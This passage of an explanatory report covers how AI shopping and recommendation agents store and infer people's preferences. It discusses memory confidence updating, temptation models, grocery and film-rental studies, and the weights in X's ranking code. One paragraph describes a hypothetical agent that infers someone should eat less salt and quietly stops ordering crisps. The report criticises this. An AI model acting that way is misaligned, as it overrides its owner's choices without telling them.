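A third approach delays the decision. *PreCoMem*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, gives each stored belief a confidence between 0 and 1, and measures how surprising each new statement is:

surprise = reliability × (λ × difference in meaning + (1 − λ) × contradiction)

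Reliability is high when one stored belief is clearly the best match for the new statement, and λ sets the balance between the other two terms. If the surprise is 0.2 or less, the system strengthens the existing belief. If it is above 0.6, the system stores the statement as a new fact and lowers its confidence in the beliefs that the statement contradicts. For values in between, it stores a tentative hypothesis, which becomes a fact if its confidence reaches 0.8 and otherwise usually fades. If a coffee drinker ordered tea once, the system would store only a hypothesis, but repeated tea orders would gradually replace the old belief.

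This approach suits the baby gifts better than a half-life does, because the agent can remember the purchases while treating "has a baby" as a guess. However, it can still count one occasion several times. Each supporting statement moves the confidence w to w + η(1 − w), where a language model chooses η based on how strong the evidence is. If the guess starts at 0.55 and η is 0.3, three supporting statements raise it to 0.69, 0.78 and 0.85. Three more messages about the same baby shower could lead the agent to treat the guess as a fact, just as ten shirts for one holiday can be counted as ten pieces of evidence. Requiring support from different occasions would be a better safeguard.

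Zhong and colleagues' system scored 85.1% with GPT-4.1 on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, against 84.0% for the next best system. The gain is small, and LoCoMo mostly measures recall of facts. The researchers also report that, on a benchmark they built to test this, the system adapted to changing preferences without overreacting to noise.

### Preferences that leak into other tasks

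An agent can store a lasting preference correctly and then apply it where it doesn't belong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* measures this in 105 scenarios that combine memories of the user's private life with a professional task. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The memory should have no effect, but it can lead the agent to choose a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

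The researchers measured what share of the important settings became worse than when the agent had no memories. With neutral memories, the share was between 5% and 12%. With memories of traits such as impatience or thrift, it rose to between 38% and 83% across the eight models.

These are worst cases, because an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove these overlaps, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Everyday rates are probably much lower, but ordinary tools are vulnerable too. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 publicly listed tools as having settings that could drift in this way. The researchers tried 50 of the flagged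 tools and induced the problem in 42.

Memory systems can make this worse by discarding the context of a preference when they store it. "I always buy the cheapest socks" may become "prefers the cheapest option", and a shopping agent could then apply that to a child's car seat. Keeping the word "socks" could help the agent avoid this mistake, but wouldn't guarantee it. In the main experiment, all the memories included their personal context, and the models still misapplied many of them.

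## Telling what people want from what tempts them

An agent can record a preference correctly, keep it up to date and apply it only where it belongs, yet still serve the person badly, because people have preferences they would rather not have. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry never runs out of milk, and it sometimes finds new foods that the owner enjoys. But the owner can't resist crisps, and before the pantry arrived, they limited how many they ate by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because they finish every bag, the pantry switches to large bags, then orders more of them, and the owner eats far more crisps than they want to.

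In the example, the pantry's maker profits only if owners like the pantry enough in the long run to buy another or recommend it to friends, so it has no interest in selling crisps. The problem comes from treating what the owner eats as a measure of what the owner wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call the task of inferring unobserved mental states from observed behaviour the inversion problem.

They compare it to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return to a submarine. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs to know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, more recordings wouldn't help. In the same way, another thousand evenings of data would let the pantry predict the owner's crisp-eating more accurately, but wouldn't show whether the owner is glad about it. Giving the pantry extra goals, such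 as low prices, wouldn't help either, because the data still wouldn't contain that information.

Weak self-control is only one reason people's choices differ from what they want. People also try new things too rarely, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. Partial solutions can still be useful. For example, once eye-tracking studies had measured how much a search result's position affects clicks, engineers could correct for it without knowing anything else about the searcher's state of mind.

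Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that inversion problems, in which an algorithm must infer people's mental states from their behaviour, are more common than problems where only behaviour matters. Most purchases for a household's pantry are probably harmless, though. For example, someone who drinks two litres of milk a week almost certainly wants that much.

### Lasting and endorsed preferences

An endorsed preference is one that the person still accepts after reflection. An impulse is a momentary pull towards something they wouldn't endorse, though the same impulse can return every night for years. Whether a preference lasts and whether the person endorses it are separate questions:

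| | The person endorses it | The person regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Plain shirts for work | Large bags of crisps every night |
| Passing | A toy for a niece's birthday | A coat bought because a countdown clock was running |

Methods for finding lasting taste only sort purchases into the rows of this table. A score based on how often, for how long and how recently someone has bought something would rate the nightly crisps as highly as the work shirts. A filter that removed one-off purchases would discard the toy along with the coat, even though the buyer really wanted the toy.

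Endorsement can also depend on the amount. The pantry's owner does want some crisps, and chose the small bags as a compromise. In a taste profile, "likes crisps, but only wants small bags in the house" would be much more accurate than "likes crisps" or "avoids crisps", which would both be misleading.

### What people choose in advance

If temptation is strongest when the tempting thing is close, people should choose with more restraint for next week than for tonight. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, looked for this pattern in over a million orders that a North American online grocer received in 2005. Customers placed the orders one to five days before delivery. The researchers compared orders by the same customer, so differences between healthy and unhealthy eaters couldn't produce the result.

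To classify the groceries, 154 people rated categories of food on two scales from 1 to 7. One measured how much a food was a "want", eaten for pleasure, and the other how much it was a "should", eaten for virtuous reasons. Subtracting the "want" rating from the "should" rating put vegetables near the top of the range and ice cream near the bottom.

For orders placed two to five days ahead, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points and lowered the share on treats by 0.04 points. On an average order of about $155, that means 37 cents more for fresh food and 7 cents less for treats. Customers also spent about 2% less in total for each extra day.

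These effects are tiny, and the pattern didn't hold for the shortest delay. Orders for the next day were, if anything, slightly healthier than orders for two days ahead. A follow-up survey of 230 people suggested that this is because people ordering for tomorrow more often have a particular meal in mind. Milkman and colleagues also point out that whatever leads someone to plan ahead in a given week, such as a calmer schedule, might also lead them to eat better.

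The same researchers found a similar pattern in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), a study of 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, held three at a time, and could keep each one as long as they liked without a fee. They were therefore choosing for the future when they added a film to the list, and for that night when they picked which disc to watch.

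The data covered 101,545 rentals over four months. Customers kept films for 12 days on average, and the same customer kept a film 2% longer, or about six hours, if it scored one standard deviation higher on the scale from "want" to "should". For a more extreme comparison, the model predicted that a customer would keep *Kokoda Front Line*, a wartime documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

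The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film was the more virtuous, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less virtuous.

A customer might keep a documentary longer because they like it more, or because they are saving it for the right mood. The more virtuous films were less popular overall, which counts against the first explanation. The delay also shrank as customers gained experience, which counts against the second and suggests that they were learning to overcome procrastination. In a separate survey, 121 people who had returned films out of order chose between three explanations. Nearly 65% said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, but a large minority, 31%, gave the sensible reason that they had kept the other film for the right mood.

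Later descriptions can overstate the result. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, cites this study for the claim that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming lowbrow ones. The study did not cover Netflix or streaming, and customers returned most pairs of films in the order they had received them.

### Replications and a contrary result

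Larger differences appeared when researchers let people change an order on the doorstep. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran a free grocery delivery programme for 389 shoppers in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles. The shoppers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, chose from 20 foods a week before delivery. On delivery day, the driver unexpectedly offered them up to four swaps.

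Of these shoppers, 46% swapped at least one item. Their final baskets contained less fruit and vegetables and more calories than their original orders. The team ran the study in Chicago, then repeated it in full in Los Angeles with the same main results. Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008) reports a similar finding from a Dutch study. About half the participants said they would choose an apple or a banana over a chocolate bar or a waffle, but 27% switched to a sweet snack when the snacks arrived a week later.

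A canteen experiment in Bavaria found no such shift in whole meals. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) had 73 people choose lunches from the full menu, both for the same day and for a week later. Participants didn't see their earlier choices when they chose again. A computer then picked one of their selections at random, and they ate it on the spot.

When choosing meals for the same day rather than in advance, people picked less healthy main dishes but healthier desserts, so the meals were about equally healthy overall. An agent that noticed only the switch from salad to a burger would conclude that the person had given in to temptation, even though they might have planned to skip the cake.

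Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. The canteen study was small, and its participants knew researchers were observing them. They chose on tablets, whereas the American shoppers had the extra food in front of them. But Danzer and Zeidler note that the Americans ate most of their groceries over the following three days, so their choice on the doorstep wasn't only about what to eat right away. Together, the studies suggest that many people choose somewhat less virtuously as the moment approaches, but that an agent shouldn't assume this of any particular person or meal.

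### A model of temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turn this idea into a model that a recommender could use. Each option has an enrichment u, which is whatever the person genuinely wants from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate pull. The person chooses the option with the highest score:

score = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose crisps have u = 1 and v = 5, and fruit has u = 3 and v = 1.

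| | Score of crisps | Score of fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 | Crisps |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | 2.7 + 0.1 = 2.8 | Fruit |

The choice changes at λ = 2/3. Below that value, adding crisps to a pantry that contains only fruit lowers the owner's enrichment from 3 to 1. In the usual models of choice, an extra option can't hurt because the person can ignore it.

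It doesn't follow that the pantry should stock only fruit, since the owner can go elsewhere. One member of the research team once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues therefore rank each item by the enrichment the person can expect if the system offers it:

expected enrichment = P × u(item) + (1 − P) × u(alternative)

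where P is the chance that the person chooses the item. Suppose the owner has λ = 0.5 and can buy chocolate next door on 80% of evenings. Chocolate has u = 0 and v = 5.5, so it scores 2.75. On the other evenings, the alternative is to eat nothing, with u and v both zero. The pantry can also stock nuts, with u = 2 and v = 4.

| Pantry stocks | Score | Evenings the owner eats it | Expected enrichment |
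|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 2 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Crisps | 3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Nuts | 3 | 100% | 2.0 |

Nuts are the best choice because they are tempting enough to compete with the chocolate and better for the owner. In this case, even crisps are a better choice than fruit. If the alternative were a good home-cooked dinner, it might be best to keep nothing tempting in the pantry.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, under the model's assumptions, picking the item with the highest expected enrichment each time is also the best long-term strategy. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this strategy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, but those users followed the model's own rule. Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate which films the site had recommended, and they assumed that temptation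 didn't affect the ratings. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model describes, but no real person has used it yet. It also needs estimates of u and v, which are hard to get.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate liking from temptation

Suppose the pantry records that its owner chose crisps over fruit. The numbers above fit this choice, with a score of 3 for crisps and 2 for fruit. But the owner may feel no temptation (λ = 1) and simply get more out of crisps, with u = 3 for crisps and u = 2 for fruit. The scores are the same, so the two explanations predict the same choice.

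More choices of the same kind won't settle the matter. For any λ below 1, the agent can assume any enrichment it likes and still match a score by setting

v = (score − λu) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5, crisps would score 3 both for someone with u = 0 and v = 6 and for someone with u = 5 and v = 1. The first person would be better off without crisps and the second values them highly, but their order histories would be identical.

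Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model behaviour using a reward function, which gives each outcome a value, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and may make mistakes. They showed that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent can't identify what someone wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the pantry's owner might be perfectly rational and have wanted every crisp they ever ate, or they might always pick the worst option and have hated every meal. Both explanations fit the record perfectly. To rule them out, the agent needs an assumption about how people go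 wrong, which it can't get from the behaviour.

People make such assumptions about one another all the time. If a friend finishes a large bag of crisps and groans "I wish I hadn't", most people assume the friend means it and take the remark as evidence of regret. An agent can use similar evidence if its designers are willing to make similar assumptions.

### Evidence that can help

Advance choices help if people give enrichment more weight when deciding ahead of time. In the crisps example, fruit's lead over crisps is 6λ − 4, which rises from −1 at λ = 0.5 to 1.4 at λ = 0.9 and 2 at λ = 1, where only enrichment counts. So if someone orders fruit in advance and takes crisps on the day, the agent can conclude that fruit has the higher enrichment, even if it doesn't know the exact value of λ on either occasion.

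This reasoning fails if u or v has changed in the meantime. Someone who ordered salad for Thursday may want soup because Thursday turned out cold. The method also can't distinguish people who choose crisps both times because they love them from people who do so because they feel tempted even a week ahead.

Return visits are another possible signal. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, model them with a point process, a statistical description of when events happen. Each visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user comes back. In simplified form:

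return rate = baseline + sum over past visits of (lasting effect + brief effect)

Both effects fade, but at different speeds. The lasting effect represents what the user got out of the visit, and the brief one represents impulse. Suppose the lasting effect halves every two weeks and the brief one every three hours. After two days, 91% of the lasting effect remains, but the brief effect has halved 16 times and is almost gone. Returns after several days therefore give the model information about lasting value, while returns within the hour mostly reflect impulse.

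Agarwal and colleagues' method assumes that impulses fade quickly and value doesn't. This is plausible for a silly video but wrong for a habit. The pantry's owner comes back to the crisps every evening, and Morewedge and colleagues point out that most smokers want to quit. Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data designed to satisfy the assumption. Return visits may be better evidence of whether a whole service is worthwhile than of which item made it so.

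Shopping agents can also learn from returned goods. Sending a coat back takes effort, and the buyer usually decides to return it after the sale countdown has ended. But unless the buyer gives a reason, the agent has to assume that they regretted wanting the coat, rather than that it fitted badly. Returns also miss many of the purchases people regret most easily, such as snacks, because people can't return food they have eaten.

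Anwar and colleagues rely on later ratings, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose the weight is 0.5 for choosing and 0.75 for rating. Crisps then get a choice score of 3 and a rating score of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. An agent that knows both weights can solve the two equations:

0.5u + 0.5v = 3
0.75u + 0.25v = 2

The solution is u = 1 and v = 5, which matches the true values. If the agent wrongly assumes that ratings reflect enrichment alone, it will estimate u = 2 for crisps, twice the true value. It will estimate 2.5 for fruit, so it will still rank fruit first, but by a much smaller margin than it should. The method also needs people to rate things, and very few people rate purchases like a bag of crisps.

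When ratings are missing, the speed of a decision may help show what people want. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that recommenders could consider how quickly people interact with content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicking on an article, with slower ones, such as reading it to the end. If people constantly click on a kind of article but rarely finish it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. An audit of Facebook found more bias in recommendations based on quick reactions than in those based on more deliberate choices.

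The speed of a choice helps an agent tell wants from temptations only if fast choices are less considered, and many fast choices are excellent. People reorder their usual milk in two seconds because they chose it years ago. They may also spend ten minutes talking themselves into a coat they can't afford. Even the slowest recorded choices may be partly impulsive, so the agent would also need to assume something about how people would choose if they reflected more than they ever do.

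The agent can also ask people what they want, but few want to answer questions about every snack. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest surveying a small sample and applying the results to similar people. In their example, a survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't mind. The pantry could then treat the two groups differently. As with other kinds of pooling, this would be wrong for an atypical person, such as a 50-year-old who eats crisps nightly without regret.

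Interpreting what people say they want also requires assumptions. Morewedge and colleagues argue that stated preferences can't simply replace behaviour, because people often know that they prefer nachos, for example, without knowing why. Combining several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses is more realistic. If someone orders small bags of crisps in advance, rates large bags poorly and says they eat too many crisps, they probably don't want large bags, because all three pieces of evidence would have to be misleading.

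An agent can act sensibly before it knows whether a person wants something or is only tempted by it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the pantry could treat fruit and vegetables as straightforward and stay open to several explanations for why its owner eats crisps. For example, it could keep ordering small bags until it has asked the owner about large ones.

### Whether the reflective self deserves priority

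All these methods look for what people want on reflection, but it isn't obvious that those preferences should take priority. If someone orders broccoli on Monday and swaps it for ice cream the following Monday, the swap shows that their preferences conflict, but not which choice was the mistake. Economists usually favour the earlier choice, a practice Sadoff and colleagues call "simply tradition".

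They estimated how much shoppers valued attributes of food, and used this to calculate how much difference the standard makes. The typical swapper lost about 5% of the basket's value by swapping if judged by people's advance choices, but gained roughly the same amount if judged by their choices at the door.

To settle the conflict, the researchers estimated a third set of values using only the foods that each person chose both times or left both times. By this standard, about half of the people who swapped were worse off for it, so removing the option to swap would help some people and harm others. The researchers estimated that forcing everyone to keep their advance choices would leave about 15% of people worse off by the advance standard and 30% by the immediate one. Applying the rule only to people whom swapping seemed to harm would cut these figures to 0.2% and 7%.

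These are predictions from a model, and the third standard would wrongly count repeated temptation as a settled preference. Someone who felt tempted by ice cream on both occasions, for example, would have chosen it twice. Still, the estimates support treating people individually instead of assuming that everyone's earlier choice was wiser.

Critics may object that this approach is paternalistic, because an adult who buys crisps has made a decision that a shopping agent should not overrule. Anwar and colleagues reply that their system imposes no values of its own, because it tries to serve the user's own goals. Every recommender has to serve either what users want on reflection or what tempts them, so one that follows clicks also favours one over the other. They suggest letting users choose between their recommender and an engagement-based one, and argue that users would always choose theirs.

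That prediction looks too confident. When Sadoff and colleagues let shoppers give up the option to make swaps later, 53% accepted, but only 44% of those who had swapped before did, compared with 60% of those who hadn't. The people who might have gained most from the restriction were less likely to want it, because they either didn't recognise the problem or didn't consider swapping a problem.

The charge of paternalism is easier to answer when the person sets the rule. The pantry's owner had already decided to keep only small bags, so an agent that sticks to small bags is following their instructions. An agent that infers from age and purchase history that someone ought to eat less salt, and quietly stops ordering crisps, is acting on its own judgement. It should at least tell the owner what it has inferred and let them reject the change. An owner who asks for a large bag for a party should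 get one.

Another objection is that reflection undervalues spontaneous pleasure. Few people plan a week ahead to eat ice cream in the street or watch a terrible film with friends, but life would be worse without such things. The measures in the grocery and film studies are open to this objection because they relied on strangers' ratings of how virtuous or indulgent foods and films seemed. An agent that used those ratings would push everyone towards vegetables and documentaries, whatever each person valued.

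The temptation model doesn't have to work that way, because enrichment means whatever the person genuinely wants, which can include fun. If someone watches *Alien vs. Predator* after a hard week and is glad they did, the film should get a high u for that evening, even if they put off a documentary to watch it. The agent needs to learn whether the person was glad afterwards, which has little to do with whether the film taught them anything. It could also leave room for unplanned pleasures, as the pantry's owner did with the small bags.

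People's ideals can also be unreliable. It is easy to add a documentary to a list or promise to eat salad from Monday, and some of these statements describe a person the speaker admires more than one they want to be. An agent that took them all literally might keep buying salad that the user throws away. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can measure true preferences, which they define as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately.

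The agent can test a person's ideal by seeing what happens when they try to live by it. If they eat the salad reluctantly but feel better for it, the ideal was probably sound and the agent should keep ordering it. If they still dislike it after a month, the agent can suggest a different vegetable. If they throw the salad away every week, the agent should ask whether they still want it, because it can't tell from their stated goal or their behaviour alone.

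## How engagement-optimised recommendation works, and how it differs from a preference model

An engagement-optimised recommender predicts how a person will respond to each item, gives each kind of response a weight, and ranks the items by their weighted totals. An agent that asks whether someone still wants the salad is trying to learn something their behaviour can't show, and the recommender doesn't need that information.

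X (formerly Twitter) is an unusually well-documented example because it publishes much of the code behind its For You feed, and in August 2026 it added the weights. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, lists the weights, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* goes through the code that uses them.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

The feed begins by collecting a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. To find the rest, the system turns the person's profile and recent activity into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts with the largest dot products, much as matrix factorisation does. It drops posts that are too old, that the person has already seen or that come from accounts they have blocked, according to the notes X (2026) published with the May version of the code.

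A larger model then reads the person's recent likes, replies and shares, and predicts how they would respond to each remaining post. It makes about sixty predictions per post. Most are probabilities, such as the chance that the person will like the post, copy its link or report it. Others are amounts, such as how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

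score = sum over all responses of (weight × predicted response)

The table shows the sum for two posts, using five of the real weights and invented predictions.

| Response | Weight | Post about a mountain walk | Post attacking cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10%, adds 0.050 | 4%, adds 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1%, adds 0.050 | 8%, adds 0.400 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5%, adds 0.100 | 0.2%, adds 0.040 |
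| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 30 seconds, adds 0.120 | 20 seconds, adds 0.080 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1%, subtracts 0.043 | 0.5%, subtracts 0.216 |
| Score | | 0.277 | 0.324 |

The post attacking cyclists scores higher because its 8% chance of a reply adds 0.4, more than the entire score of the post about the walk. That 8% includes furious replies as well as friendly ones.

Several adjustments follow. Posts from accounts the person doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. If the person follows the walker but not the critic of cyclists, the attack falls to 0.243 and the walk comes first. Further posts by the same author also lose part of their score:

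multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Another step penalises posts that closely resemble one another, and one post by a little-known author may move up to about 15th place. The system keeps the best 50 posts, removes any that fail a final check for problems such as spam or violence, and sends 35 to the person's screen, with adverts among them.

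The service then records what the person does, adds it to the history that the model uses next time, and retrains the model on the accumulated records. Suppose the model gave a post an 8% chance of a reply. If the person replied, retraining raises the model's estimate for similar posts, and if they scrolled past, it lowers the estimate slightly. The model therefore gets better at finding posts that this person will reply to, whatever their reasons for replying.

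An engagement-optimised system can favour anger without anyone programming it to. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, quotes an expert who argues that it is enough for the model to have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Like an order history, engagement records contain nothing about what the person never saw.

### What the weights mean

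As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights X published apply to predictions about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the reports a post has already received. So people were wrong to claim, soon after the weights came out, that one report cancels out 468 likes because a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. If a viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, that subtracts 0.023 from the score. A drop of 4.7 percentage points in the chance of a like would have the same effect.

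According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how important an action is and how often people do it, so they don't clearly show what X values either. If people like posts 40 times as often as they copy links, a weight of 0.5 for liking and 20 for copying gives the two actions equal influence on the average score.

X said it released the code partly so that people could find out "why they see particular content", Social Media Today reports. The weights explain only part of this. X says in its notes that it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, so the reasons for a particular prediction are inside a large trained model.

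People choose the weights and change them often. In the version of the algorithm that Twitter released in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. In the August 2026 version, a reply is worth five reposts, the new name for retweets. A like is worth half a repost in both versions.

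A recent change at X shows why a platform might alter these weights. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. In July, X increased the weight on replies to friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier called the change a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, a fourfold increase. The change applies to original posts between accounts that follow each other. If the walker in the example were such a friend, the score for the walk post would rise from 0.277 to 0.427, well above the score for the post attacking cyclists.

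The August weights may already be out of date. In October, Elon Musk, who owns X, described new models that would better predict how long people view posts and whether they read them to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Reading to the end is still a form of engagement, though it is probably a better sign of interest than an angry reply.

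### A model of one session

Like the smart pantry, a platform can serve people badly even if its owner cares only about their interests, as *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows with a simple model.

They divide a user into two decision-makers. The reflective side looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. The impulsive side reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe what happens when someone opens, say, a video app:

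- v is the average value of a video to the reflective side, for as long as it wants to watch.
- W is the value of what the person could otherwise do in the time one video takes.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective side still wants another.
- p is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive side, so that the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The researchers call this "moreishness".

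The person watches one video, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted videos is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each is worth v to the person and takes time worth W, so their expected net benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q).

Once the reflective side has had enough, the person can leave only when a video fails to hook them. The last wanted video leads to an unwanted one with probability p, which leads to another with probability p, and so on. The expected number of unwanted videos is p + p² + …, or p/(1 − p). They are worth nothing to the reflective side, and each still costs W. Adding the wanted and unwanted videos gives

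expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

These formulas apply to a user who opens the app. The user's reflective side also decides whether to open it, and won't if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so the person wants five videos on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish.

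| p | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

If the platform measures success by session length, each reduction in p down to 5/6 looks like an improvement. If p falls any further, the user quits, without session length having declined first. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest exactly where the user gains nothing. They compare this to heavy users who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts.

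### Why session length is ambiguous

Better videos can lengthen sessions as much as more compulsive ones. At p = 0, the person watches five videos and gains 5. If the platform finds videos that hold the reflective side's interest for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 8/9, the expected length and the benefit both rise to 9. If it instead makes the videos more compulsive, raising p to 0.8, the expected length also rises to 9, but the benefit falls from 5 to 1. A platform that measures only average session length can't tell these two changes apart.

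Session length can also stay the same when the benefit rises. If the average value of a wanted video, v, rises from 2 to 3 while p and q stay the same, the benefit goes from 5 to 10. The session length is still 5 because its formula doesn't include v.

Longer sessions benefit the user more when the extra videos are ones they want. Each extra wanted video adds v − W to the benefit, while each unwanted one subtracts W. So if p stays fixed and v is greater than W, any increase in session length must come from q, and longer sessions mean happier users. Educational videos that few people watch compulsively might meet these conditions fairly well.

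Many changes affect several of these numbers at once. A funnier video may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. Suppose each video's value is 2 + p, with W and q as before. At p = 0, the benefit is 5. At p = 0.5, the person watches six videos and the benefit rises to 6.5. At p = 0.8, they watch nine and the benefit falls back to 5, and above about p = 0.905 they quit. A platform that refused to show anything moreish would therefore miss the improvement at p = 0.5, but it would also lose that improvement if it kept lengthening sessions.

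The problem remains even if the software works for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a browser plug-in that reorders a feed using only its owner's activity. Without other information, it would also have to favour whatever its owner engages with most. A curation agent that learned only from viewing time would have the same problem, even if its owner paid for it and it carried no adverts.

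### The model's assumptions

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, so an unplanned sixth video counts as a pure loss even if the person laughed throughout. The earlier objections about spontaneous pleasure cast doubt on this assumption.

The model also assumes that users predict their own weakness correctly. Someone who believes p is 0.5 when it is 0.9 expects to gain 4, but watches 14 videos on average and loses 4. They return the next evening if they keep making the same mistake. Real sessions can therefore leave users worse off than if they hadn't watched, which the model rules out for anyone who takes part.

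The model treats videos as independent draws from one unchanging mix, so the platform can't save its best video until someone is about to leave. The model also leaves out habit formation, where watching tonight makes watching tomorrow harder to resist. And its platform observes only session length, whereas real platforms also have data on skips, ratings and complaints.

The main version of the model assumes that the reflective side's interest ends suddenly. This assumption matters less, because users behave in much the same way in another version, where each video is worth a little less than the one before.

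The model shows that good intentions and accurate data on session length aren't enough, even if the typical p is small. None of this measures how large the problem is on a real service.

### Missing what a few people would love

Engagement and benefit can differ even without temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick whatever is best for them. At each visit, the platform offers two items, and the user chooses one or neither. Popular items have an average value of 1 for everybody. Niche items have an average value of −1 for most people but are worth a great deal to a few fans.

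Under the logit formula, a user offered two popular items chooses one of them 84.5% of the time. This falls to 75.5% if one of the two is a niche item that doesn't suit the user. If fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never offering those items, so it never finds out who the fans are.

Suppose one user in 100 is a fan of a niche item. The model then sets the item's value to that user at 99. Offering the item raises the chance that the fan chooses something from 84.5% to almost 100%, a modest gain in engagement compared with the very large gain in value. A click shows that the user preferred an item to the alternatives, but not by how much.

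Besbes and colleagues propose offering one item of each kind at first, then dropping the niche item if the user's choices suggest that they don't like it. For a platform that optimises only for the current visit, this lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' utility by 29.3%. If each future visit counts for 1% less than the one before it, the loss of engagement shrinks to 0.12% and the gain in utility rises to 53.4%.

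The size of the gain depends on the extreme numbers in the model, because almost all of it goes to the few fans of niche items. But in simulations with a wider range of tastes, never offering niche items still increased engagement very little and left users much worse off.

### Two designs compared

The table compares a typical engagement-optimised recommender with a typical agent that uses a preference model.

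| | Engagement-optimised recommender | Agent with a preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The responses that the platform values most | Options that are good for the person, by the standard its designers adopt |
| Evidence | Clicks, replies and viewing time, in huge quantities | Purchases, returns, ratings, stated limits and answers to questions, often only a few of each |
| Time horizon | Usually the current session, sometimes return visits over weeks | The useful life of the choice, which may be five winters for a coat |
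| Output | A long ranked feed for the person to scroll through | A short list, a single pick or a completed order |
| Source of revenue | Mostly advertising | A subscription, a commission or a shop's profit on the sale |
| Cost of an error | A few wasted seconds, repeated many times a day | Money, the trouble of a return or a coat nobody wears |

Engagement models and preference models differ mainly in their objective and the evidence they learn from. X could keep every stage of its feed and train the large model to predict whether a person would say, a week later, that they were glad to have seen a post. The feed already reserves its 12th slot for an occasional survey, where X could ask this, although it would collect far fewer answers than clicks. A developer who fitted the logit model for plain and patterned shirts to late-night clicks on flash sales would have an engagement model, even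 if they called its output "utility".

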